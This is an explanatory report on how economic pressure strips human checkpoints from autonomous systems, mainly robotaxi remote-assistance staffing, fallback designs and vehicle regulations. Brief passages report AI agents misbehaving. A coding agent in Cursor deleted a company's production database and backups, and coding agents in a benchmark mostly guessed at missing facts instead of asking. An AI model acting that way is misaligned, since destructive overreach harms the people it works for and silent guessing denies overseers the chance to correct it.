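# How economic pressure removes human intervention points from autonomous agents

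## Points where a human can step in, and what replaces them

When a traffic light loses power, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, treats the junction as a four-way stop. It usually takes its turn and drives on, but occasionally the software first sends a question to a remote staff member, who confirms or corrects the car's choice. Waymo set up these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

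An intervention point is a moment in a machine's operation when a person can approve, correct, redirect or stop it, such as when the machine waits for an answer. Delivery drones have intervention points, and so do AI software agents, which are programs built around a language model that use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks of many steps. Each intervention point costs money because someone is paid to answer and the machine does less work while it waits. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal article, notes that oversight can undermine an agent's main benefit, its ability to work alone.

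Companies therefore have a standing reason to remove intervention points. They do it by giving the machine a fallback, an action it takes by itself when it cannot continue as planned or when no person answers. For example, after a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 produced a backlog of confirmation requests, Waymo began updating its cars to cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively.

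### Four kinds of intervention point

Approval before an action is the strictest kind of intervention point. The machine proposes a step and waits for a person to allow it, as when a bank holds a large transfer until the customer confirms it. The person sees the proposal even if the machine has detected no problem, so they can catch mistakes the machine missed before those mistakes have any effect. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the software that developers build around language models, contrasts approval with review after the action, where a person inspects the result. Later review suits a draft or a code change, which someone can still discard, but it is little help with an email that has already been sent. Approval becomes less reliable when requests come too often or under time pressure, because reviewers then do worse work, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) points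 out.

An agent escalates when it asks a person to decide or help. The trigger might be an irreversible operation or a confidence score below some threshold. Driverless cars rely heavily on escalation. According to Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, they generally stop when the software is unsure and ask for remote assistance, meaning advice from staff outside the vehicle (Fortune, 2025). Escalation is much cheaper than approval because people handle only the exceptions, but it catches only the problems that the agent detects.

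*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured how much that leaves out for coding agents. The benchmark has 300 programming and database tasks, each with several necessary pieces of information missing or unclear, about 1,100 gaps in all. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who gave the missing fact only if the agent asked about it specifically. Leading models solved 75 to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but 4 to 24% when they had to judge when to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps in the database tasks. It mostly assumed an answer and carried on.

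These numbers overstate the problem in ordinary work, since the researchers built every task so that nobody could pass it without asking. The models date from early 2026, and developers have since replaced them. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it solved more tasks as a result. Such training lets escalation catch more problems, but escalation still depends on the machine to detect them.

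The cost of asking a person for help affects when an agent should ask. Suppose a task is worth V if it succeeds, a person would get it right with probability q, and asking costs c in wages and delay. If the agent's own chance of success is p, it should ask whenever p is below q − c/V. If q is 0.95 and c is 5% of V, the agent should ask whenever p is below 0.90. If staff become scarce and c rises to 25% of V, it should ask only when p is below 0.70. But the agent can only estimate p, and if it estimates 0.95 when the true value is 0.30, it will not ask in either case. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) develops a fuller version of this rule, for a weaker model that hands over to a stronger one, and proves that the method's losses depend on how well the estimates match actual success.

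The restaurant-booking firm OpenTable uses customer-service agents whose threshold for handing a case to a person can change when staffing is tight. A complaint that would reach a person on a quiet day could then stay with the software on a busy one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) takes this example from the software company Salesforce.

A person who watches a machine continuously can step in without waiting for an alert. A safety driver does this behind the wheel of a test car, as does a programmer who follows an agent's steps on the screen and pauses it when it goes wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists such real-time monitoring among four forms of oversight work that developers do. A watcher can catch errors the machine has not detected, as well as things outside the machine's representation of its task. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design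 Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a driver who sees a group of preschool children approaching and halts the automatic parking until they have passed.

Watching is also the most expensive kind of oversight, because it takes a person's attention for the whole run. People tend to check a machine less over time if it is usually right, and some failures happen too fast for anyone watching to stop them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a case in which a coding agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

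The power to stop is the ability to halt the machine whether or not it has asked for anything. It can catch any problem that someone notices in time, if that person has a working control and decides to use it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) shows how much depends on that decision. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Even with training, airline pilots break off only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches that they are supposed to abandon.

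Stopping is not always safe, either. An escalator can halt at once, but operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order because a sudden halt may cause the release they want to prevent. AI systems often lack a stop control altogether. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 he kept. Where a stop was possible in principle, physical and agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while for informational and economic harms the main gap was legal authority.

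### Four kinds of fallback

Graceful degradation means continuing with reduced speed, scope or function after a fault instead of stopping. Many cars have a "limp mode" that limits power when the engine computer detects a serious fault, so that the driver can still reach a garage. The driver learns of the fault from a warning light and the car's sluggishness. Video calls similarly lower their picture quality on a weak connection, and the people on the call may never know. In a fleet without drivers, someone learns of the fault only if the software sends a notice and a person reads it.

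People can also reduce a machine's scope themselves. In November 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways after they had repeatedly entered closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision. The service continued in reduced form, but a California regulator and then the company made that decision, not the cars. According to the company's account in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car might enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. The software seems not to have detected the fault, in which case neither escalation nor an automatic fallback would have helped, though the report does not cover whether any car asked for assistance.

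A retry automatically repeats a failed step without asking anyone. If a receiving mail server is down, the sending server tries again later, and the writer normally hears about it only if delivery is badly late or fails for good. A successful retry therefore tends to hide the fault that made it necessary. For software agents, retrying is a direct alternative to escalating to a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models an agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search the records again or ask a person whom it shares with other agents. Once the agent has no other work to do, two thresholds on the number of failed searches determine the best choice. That choice also depends on the other agents, since a question from one of them keeps the rest waiting.

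A safe stop ends the activity and leaves the machine in a state that its designers consider low-risk. A gas boiler shuts off its fuel when the flame goes out and stays off until someone resets it. The household finds out when the house gets cold. A driverless car makes a safe stop by pulling over and parking, but the first person to notice may be a driver stuck behind it. Designers can combine a safe stop with an escalation, as Koopman describes, and Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes for the machine to stop itself before summoning a person.

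Return to base is a fallback in which the machine travels back to its launch point or depot by itself. A camera drone that loses its radio link flies back to where it took off, and the pilot sees it arrive. A robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery drives to its dock, recharges and often resumes where it left off, so the owner may not notice the interruption unless the robot fails to resume and leaves the floor half cleaned.

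Whether a person learns of a fallback depends mainly on whether the work visibly stopped, and little on how serious the fault was. Degradation and retries keep the work going, so they can continue for a long time without anyone looking into the cause, unless someone has built in a notice.

### Keeping a task going, and judging whether it should go on

A human check can do two different jobs. One is to keep the task going by supplying a missing fact, freeing a stuck vehicle, or confirming a choice. The other is to judge whether the task should go on at all. A staff member who clears a waiting car to cross a dark junction is doing the first job. If the same person notices a fire crew working in the road beyond and sends the car another way, they are doing the second, even though the request was only about the junction.

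A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows that a car can stop without human help and still rely on a person afterwards. A Waymo car braked, struck a child who was walking near a school, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. The child had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote assistance agent then called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb. The car stayed there until the police came.

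The legal paper *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) draws finer distinctions, separating corrective roles, such as fixing errors, from resilience, justification, dignity and accountability roles. The coarser division is enough to show what a fallback may leave out. In an example from Herrmann, factory software reads pressure fluctuations in a pump and orders a replacement. Before the repair goes ahead, someone should check whether the pump is really failing and whether the cost is justified, particularly while the system is new and false alarms are common. Suppose the factory drops that check and lets the software place orders directly, with a retry if the supplier's website is down. Unnecessary repairs then go ahead along with the necessary ones, because the retry only helps orders go through and nobody decides whether they should be placed.

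A fallback applies a judgment that engineers made in advance, such as that a boiler without a flame should shut down. That is enough for a boiler, because the situations are few and alike. It is much less adequate for a car in traffic or an agent with access to a company's files, because the engineers had to judge a whole class of situations without seeing the one that arose.

Some human checks do harm. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was loading children. Its software then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. There was no crash. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car had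 acted correctly until it received the wrong answer from a person. The cars would not necessarily have done better alone, though, since the local school district had reported other Waymo cars passing its buses, and the company had recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to update the software.

Other checks achieve little through no fault of the person making them. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) classifies the ways human-in-the-loop arrangements fail and warns against scapegoating someone who could not have prevented the failure. Checks can also interrupt an agent needlessly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, observes that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, while one that never stops to ask may misread what its user wanted. Herrmann argues that an organisation should replace or reconfigure a system that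 routinely needs human intervention, and that too little trust in a machine wastes effort, while too much is dangerous.

The best argument for removing a check is that it frees attention for a better one, and there is some evidence that this happens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's data on agents in use, which suggest that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have replaced approving each action with watching the agent and stopping it when necessary. But those users were still working directly with the agent. A fleet operator that drops a confirmation step can give its remote staff more time for difficult decisions, or it can employ fewer of them. If it dropped the step to cut labour costs, it is more likely to employ fewer.

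## What remote staff cost a robotaxi fleet

The software in a Waymo car does all the driving. When it meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a question to an operations centre, where a person answers, and the software uses or rejects the answer. The exchange usually takes seconds, after which the person is free to help a different car. Remote staff do not watch the cars, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects even the comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

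Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, described a similar arrangement in its reply to Edward Markey, a US senator who questioned seven companies about their remote staff in February 2026. If nobody answers an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars keep making decisions while they wait for remote staff, and that they resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before anyone answers. The software sometimes requests help as a precaution even when it could confidently proceed. It can also delay acting on advice. In a video Waymo published, a car waits before taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it.

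Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or clean. Others require staff to suggest a path around an obstacle. Staff must pass a test for each kind of request they handle. A senior group in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, this group can also prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, though by February 2026 they had done so only in training.

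### The cost per mile

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per person. Each week, the fleet drove over 4 million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week, or about 10.6 seconds per mile and 1.8 minutes per ride. At an assumed $30 an hour, the staff cost about 9 cents a mile.

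The 10.6 seconds is paid time, so it includes the senior group's hours and the time staff spend waiting for requests. Staff must spend less time than that advising cars on their driving, though nobody outside the company knows how much less. The cost could also be lower, because about half the staff work in the Philippines. If they cost $10 an hour and the American half cost $30, the average falls to about 6 cents a mile. The company also needs to employ more people than are on duty at any one time, since filling 70 seats day and night takes nearly 300 people on 40-hour weeks.

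A safety driver in every car would cost far more. If a robotaxi averages 15 mph, including stops in traffic, each mile takes four minutes of the driver's time, which costs $2 at $30 an hour. For 4 million miles a week, the drivers would cost $8 million, compared with roughly $350,000 for the remote staff. Replacing the drivers with remote staff therefore cuts this labour cost by about 96%.

The figure of 43 cars per person overstates how many cars each person serves at once, because some of the fleet is always parked, charging or being cleaned. At 15 mph, 4 million miles a week takes about 267,000 hours of driving, so an average of about 1,590 cars are moving at any time, or about 23 per person on duty. The ratio could be quite different at busy hours, since Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

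Waymo's fleet has grown since February. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reported around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas in October. The February count of remote staff still seems to be the latest public one. To keep one person for every 43 cars, Waymo would now need 93 to 105 people on duty. If it has fewer, either the cars need help less often or the staff have less idle time.

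Tesla had saved less this way by spring 2026. Its robotaxi service in Austin began in June 2025, and most of the cars still carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat when techyes (2026) reported on the companies' replies to Markey. A monitor in the passenger seat costs as much per mile as one behind the wheel, so a company saves on wages only once the monitor leaves the car. Tesla also gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. As a last resort, they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Tesla told Markey that this avoids waiting for someone to travel to the car and move it.

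### How many cars one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can serve without leaving any of them waiting. Suppose that a car drives by itself for a time N and then needs help for a time I. While the first car is driving by itself, the person has time to help N/I other cars. Counting the first car as well, the fan-out is

F = N/I + 1.

If a car needs 30 seconds of help after every 20 minutes of driving, N/I is 1,200 seconds divided by 30, or 40, and one person can serve 41 cars. This is close to Waymo's 43 only by coincidence. Waymo publishes neither N nor I, and many other pairs of values would give the same ratio.

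A company with 3,000 such cars on the road would need about 73 people on duty. If better software doubled the driving time between requests to 40 minutes, fan-out would rise to 81 and 37 people would be enough. The payroll falls by slightly less than half because staff time per car is proportional to I/(N + I), and I, the time spent on each answer, has not changed. The gain is smaller for a machine that needs help often. If N and I are both 30 seconds, one person can serve two machines, and doubling N raises that only to three, which cuts the payroll by a third.

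Faster answers save money, just as less frequent questions do. Cutting the 30-second answer to 15 seconds also gives a fan-out of 81. Waymo measures its staff on handling time as well as correctness, and Motional, another robotaxi developer, tracks how long its staff take to connect and resolve a request. Staff under pressure to answer quickly have less time to notice anything the request did not cover.

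Motional's letter also describes how requests for remote help become rarer. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6% by early 2026, after improvements in lane changing and avoidance. The company also turns paths that its staff have reviewed into training data, which can help prevent later requests. Expansion makes requests more common. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting unexpected situations as Waymo enters new cities.

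Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, of Brigham Young University, developed the fan-out formula in the early 2000s for people directing several robots at once. It works best if requests arrive one at a time, which they rarely do. Mary Cummings, who studies how people supervise drones, and her colleagues later added waiting time to the formula. A machine may have to wait in a queue, and then wait again while the person works out the situation. Both delays reduce the number of machines that one person can serve well.

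Cars can wait a long time for help even when the average workload looks manageable. With 41 cars requesting help at random times, the person in the example would have no spare time. With 33 cars, they would be busy about 80% of the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes for a 30-second answer. With 20 cars, the wait is about 30 seconds. If ten people share the requests from 330 cars, each is still busy 80% of the time, but the average wait drops to about six seconds. A large fleet can therefore keep its staff busier than a small one without making cars wait longer. Waymo uses a shared pool of this kind.

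This advantage depends on the cars needing help at different times. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models a driverless New York taxi fleet whose requests arrive in groups, as they might when one event affects many cars. A company then has to staff for the size of the groups as well as for average demand. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if each car needed five minutes of help once in 397 hours. An emergency that produced 147,000 requests at once would leave nearly eight cars for each operator. The 397-hour figure is also optimistic, because it is based on how often Waymo's system disengaged in California in 2018, not on how often a car asks for advice.

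A remote assistant at Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, handled such a surge after fallback systems brought many cars to the side of the road. She had to check that each had stopped safely and call the passengers still inside, which took several hours, according to KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*. A fallback can thus function as designed and still create more work than the staff can easily handle. Waymo had a similar problem with the backlog of requests during the December 2025 blackout.

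A company can prepare for surges by paying for spare staff, reducing how often the cars request help, or running fewer cars. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and told Markey that it will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Running fewer cars keeps the human check in place, but the company loses rides.

In 2023 Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, disclosed more about its staffing than Waymo and its rivals later told Markey. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote that remote staff assisted the cars 2 to 4% of the time on average in complex urban environments. Based on that average alone, one person could serve 25 to 50 cars. Cruise said it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, which left considerable spare capacity. The news that people often helped the cars caused a stir, but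 Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that it should not have, because other companies also use remote staff, with good reason.

Vogt also thought the share was already low enough that reducing it further would save little. The arithmetic supports him, at least for wages. With the same assumptions as before, $30 an hour and 15 mph, the cost falls steeply at first and then hardly at all:

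| Cars on the road per person on duty | Staff cost per mile |
|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 |
| 5 | 40 cents |
| 10 | 20 cents |
| 20 | 10 cents |
| 40 | 5 cents |
| 80 | 2.5 cents |

Raising the number of cars per worker from one to ten saves $1.80 a mile, while raising it from 40 to 80 saves 2.5 cents. The pressure to remove the driver was therefore much stronger than the pressure to remove the remaining questions to remote staff. That second pressure persists, however, because at Waymo's February mileage, halving the remote payroll would save about $9 million a year, and more as the fleet grows.

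### The rest of the payroll

*AI Behind the Wheel*, a dissertation by Leah Kaplan of George Washington University, calls the prospect of lower operating costs "arguably the primary driver of investment" in autonomous vehicles. Remote advice is only one of the jobs a robotaxi service pays for. Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) set out to count the others in *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*. They built cost models of a traditional taxi service and a robotaxi service from the ground up, using observations of commercial services, interviews with 27 experts in operations and regulation, and archival documents.

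In Kaplan and colleagues' robotaxi model, labour remained a significant cost, but the service was still cheaper to operate than a traditional taxi service. Moving the work from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76%, and the remaining jobs would tend to pay better. They also found that costs rise sharply when there are few vehicles per worker, but that companies reach economies of scale fairly quickly. The table above shows the same pattern for remote staff alone.

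Whether robotaxis could compete depended most on how much of the time the cars were in use and how many miles they drove in a year. This suggests that a stopped car matters more to the company than the wages of the person who helps it. At $30 an hour, a 30-second answer costs 25 cents. Waymo's February figures work out to about one and a half rides per hour of driving, so a car stopped for an hour misses one or two fares and may also block a street. A fallback that keeps the car moving is therefore worth more to the company than the staff time it saves.

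Removing the driver also changes who notices what. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), Kaplan explains that the driver's work splits into roles such as remote operation, customer support, fleet maintenance and incident coordination. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026), in *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, studied all the tasks in a taxi service, while earlier research had looked at parts of the work such as driving. They drew on government data on occupations, direct observation, interviews and archives, and found that companies regroup the tasks into new roles in three ways, which they call distributing, consolidating and scaffolding.

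Waymo's cleanliness checks are a small example. A taxi driver can notice a spilled drink without being asked, but a remote worker sees it only if the system sends a request. A driver might also notice that a passenger is ill or that the brakes feel wrong. When the driver's job is split up, different people or sensors take over these observations, and some may no longer be made at all. The cost models include the jobs that remain but leave out the cost of losing those observations.

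### What the companies would not disclose

On 3 February 2026, Markey sent letters to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His 14 questions included how often remote sessions take place and what proportion of them change the car's driving plan. Those two figures are close to what the fan-out formula needs. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

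The companies gave several reasons. Waymo called the rates trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. It also argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives, since the cars resolve most of them unaided. May Mobility said that its rates change constantly and that companies have no standard way of counting, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited concerns about security, privacy and proprietary information.

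The objection about raw counts is partly valid, because a company whose cars request help with every dirty seat would look worse than one whose cars never request help, even if the first were safer. Reporting requests by type would solve much of this problem, and Waymo already certifies its staff by request type. The commercial argument is harder to assess from outside. A competitor could learn something from a precise request rate, but it can already calculate from Waymo's published staffing that staff spend at most 10.6 seconds per mile.

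The companies were more open about where their staff work. Of the seven, only Waymo had remote staff overseas, in two cities in the Philippines. It requires them to hold a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says it has several sites to provide round-the-clock service and resilience. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that distance adds delay, that foreign laws may apply to the data, and that these workers have not passed an American driving test.

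Waymo's median one-way delay between car and remote staff is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. Nuro reported 200. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the staff and 80 to travel back. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard setting a limit for remote advice.

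When remote staff give advice, an extra tenth of a second probably matters little, because they need seconds to read the question and answer it. The accuracy of the answer matters more. The wrong answer in the Austin school-bus case came from Michigan, so the distance to the Philippines cannot explain it. As Markey's office points out, the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

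Senator Edward J. Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to investigate. He also announced legislation that would set standards for delays and for the location and qualifications of remote staff, and would require companies to report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Zoox told Markey that it meets California's existing training requirements for remote staff.

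Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed industry best practice. But the crash record reflects the cars and the remote staff together, at the staffing levels of the time, so it cannot show how many crashes the staff prevented or how safe the cars would be with half as many staff.

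Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially, that it expected them to keep falling, and that staffing would change accordingly. Requests can fall because the software drives better or because engineers let it proceed with less certainty before asking, and the payroll shrinks by the same amount either way. To tell which has happened, an outsider would need to know how often a person's answer changed what the car was going to do, and how often that change was right. Markey asked for the first figure, and Waymo withheld it as confidential.

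## Vehicle rules on what happens when no human takes over

A taxi company saves a driver's wages only where the law lets the car travel without a driver. Most vehicle rules make this permission depend on whether the car can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The European Union defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and calls the driving that leads to it a minimal risk manoeuvre.

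The idea comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks. That person becomes the driver during the fallback, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *The road to autonomous vehicles* (2021). At Level 4, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition without human help, even after a fault in its equipment.

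A Level 3 system can let a driver stop watching the road, but the company still has to pay someone to be ready to take over. The savings calculated for Waymo's fleet therefore begin at Level 4, where a working machine fallback lets the company remove that person. J3016 is a voluntary standard, but some lawmakers use it in their laws. California, for example, uses its levels to decide which vehicles count as autonomous.

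A minimal risk condition can still be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that it is only the least risky state available in the circumstances, which could mean standing in a traffic lane. Reaching it can also cause harm, as when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over in October 2023.

### Ten seconds for the driver

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car on motorways while the person in the driver's seat does something else. Countries agreed on it in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h, then raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes in 2022. The EU applies it to automated cars that still need a driver.

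The system must keep checking that the driver is available. The driver must be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the system must have detected at least two signs of attention, such as eye movements or use of the controls, in the past 30 seconds. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a takeover request and keeps driving. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds.

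If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request began, unless there is a severe fault. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. When a handover is foreseeable, for instance before a motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does not respond.

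At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at the normal limit then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. An unresponsive driver therefore has at least 19 seconds between the takeover request and the standstill, during which the car covers more than half a kilometre.

Under Regulation 157, the driver first has a chance to prevent the stop by taking over. After a stop, the car may not move off without manual input, and the driver has to restart it before using the system again.

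### The EU's optional remote operator

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate EU rules for vehicles without a driver. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and automated parking. The vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the limits of its operating conditions or when a failure prevents it from driving, and it must aim to do so after a crash. It must stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road, again aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. There is no waiting period because the vehicle does not have to give anyone a chance to take over.

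A manufacturer can still include a remote intervention operator in its safety plan. This person can switch the driving system on or off, request a minimal risk manoeuvre, change the route, help passengers, and confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary vehicle proposes. After a stop, the operator can ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. In the United States, Waymo's senior staff have a similar power to move a vehicle at 2 mph.

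The remote operator may not drive the vehicle. The regulation allows manual driving by remote control after a stop, but only at up to 6 km/h and by someone who is in sight of the vehicle and no more than 10 metres away. So if the software cannot move a stranded vehicle, the company has to send someone to it. Tesla avoids that trip by driving vehicles remotely.

The regulation does not require a remote operator. If a manufacturer chooses to have one, it must also provide equipment such as a video link for passengers to call the operator, cameras showing the inside and surroundings of the vehicle, and a way to open powered doors remotely. A manufacturer without an operator can omit these if the approval authority accepts its safety plan. Every vehicle must still let passengers request a stop, so they have an intervention point even without remote support.

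The vehicle may also resume driving without a person's approval. It may leave the minimal risk condition once its self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone, even after a crash. The international standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter, according to Kröger and Brettin, because it always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes.

The regulations list nearly 30 possible reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including a sensor fault, a lost radio link, sudden ice and a violent passenger. A self-check suits some of these much better than others, because software can test whether a sensor is working again but may have no test for a hazard its designers never considered. The regulations also give little guidance for a vehicle that has only partly recovered, such as one that can drive but has lost its backup power supply.

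Kröger and Brettin also doubt that handing the problem to a person solves it. An operator may have little to do for hours, then suddenly have to understand an unfamiliar situation from incomplete data, perhaps while supporting other vehicles. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make errors, though fewer with experience. They think better technology could eventually replace the operator, but outside help seems indispensable at least while companies are introducing these vehicles. Their analysis concerns private cars, whose operators might know less about each vehicle and its surroundings than the staff of a robotaxi company working in one city.

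In March 2026, the EU amended the regulation, mainly to let manufacturers sell cars with automated parking in unlimited numbers. Until then, fully automated vehicles had come under a scheme that capped each type at 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits automated parking to 30 km/h and requires the operating manual to define every role needed for safe operation. If a positioning error makes a car appear to have left its permitted area, the car can carry on once it confirms it is still inside. If a car has stopped in a minimal risk condition, a driver may switch to manual mode and drive it away. The amendment did not change what remote operators may do or lift the ban on their driving.

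### A required supervisor in Germany and a responsible company in the UK

EU approval covers the vehicle and its driving system, but member states can still regulate how vehicles operate in traffic. Germany has done so with its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres from outside the vehicle.

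If a fallen tree, for example, blocks the lane and the car can get past only by breaking a traffic rule, the car must stop in a minimal risk condition, propose a way to continue and send the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. The supervisor then decides whether to allow the manoeuvre. Kröger and Brettin add that the supervisor must suggest an alternative if the stationary car requests one. The car must check that suggestion and reject it if it would endanger people. A similar check might have prevented the school-bus error in Austin.

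Even when a vehicle has a supervisor, German law requires it to reach a minimal risk condition by itself at a system limit, after a technical fault that impairs its driving, or at the edge of its permitted operating area. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) suggests that a vehicle at that edge would probably have to stop rather than continue with remote help. The vehicle must also stop if it loses its radio link to the supervisor, so a company cannot save money by letting its vehicles drive on in places without a connection.

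After a stop, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take any measures needed for road safety. The law does not define "immediately" in seconds. It also does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously, and it sets no limit on how many vehicles one supervisor can handle.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that is safe only because a remote worker is ready to brake would therefore not meet this definition, but occasional advice of the kind Waymo's staff give seems compatible with it.

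The Act distinguishes between journeys with and without a "user-in-charge", a person in the vehicle who can take over. While the car drives itself, this person is generally not liable for how it drives. If the car issues a takeover request, it must give the person enough time to respond, and it must be able to handle a failure to respond safely. The person's immunity ends when that time runs out. The Act does not set a single response time for all vehicles, such as the ten seconds in Regulation 157.

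If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator, normally a company, is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act leaves the operator's staffing to licensing regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The British vocabulary for automated vehicles gives the stop a broader purpose than the EU does. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) refers to reducing the risk of a collision "or other loss", which could include harm to a passenger who needs medical help.

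### The UN framework of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. Their technical content is largely the same. Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

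The UN rules distinguish between two kinds of automated driving feature, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. An ADSF-1 feature relies on a fallback user, who must be ready to take control, while an ADSF-2 feature works without one. If an ADSF-1 feature signals that it needs help and the user is missing or does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". This new UN term replaces "minimal risk condition" and avoids suggesting that the remaining risk is as low as possible.

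The framework relies heavily on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, record data on board and report safety problems after the vehicles enter service. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft global regulation set no quantitative performance requirements, so it seems to have had no counterpart to Regulation 157's ten-second wait. Without a fixed wait, a manufacturer can choose one that suits the vehicle and the situation, but outsiders have to trust its argument for that choice.

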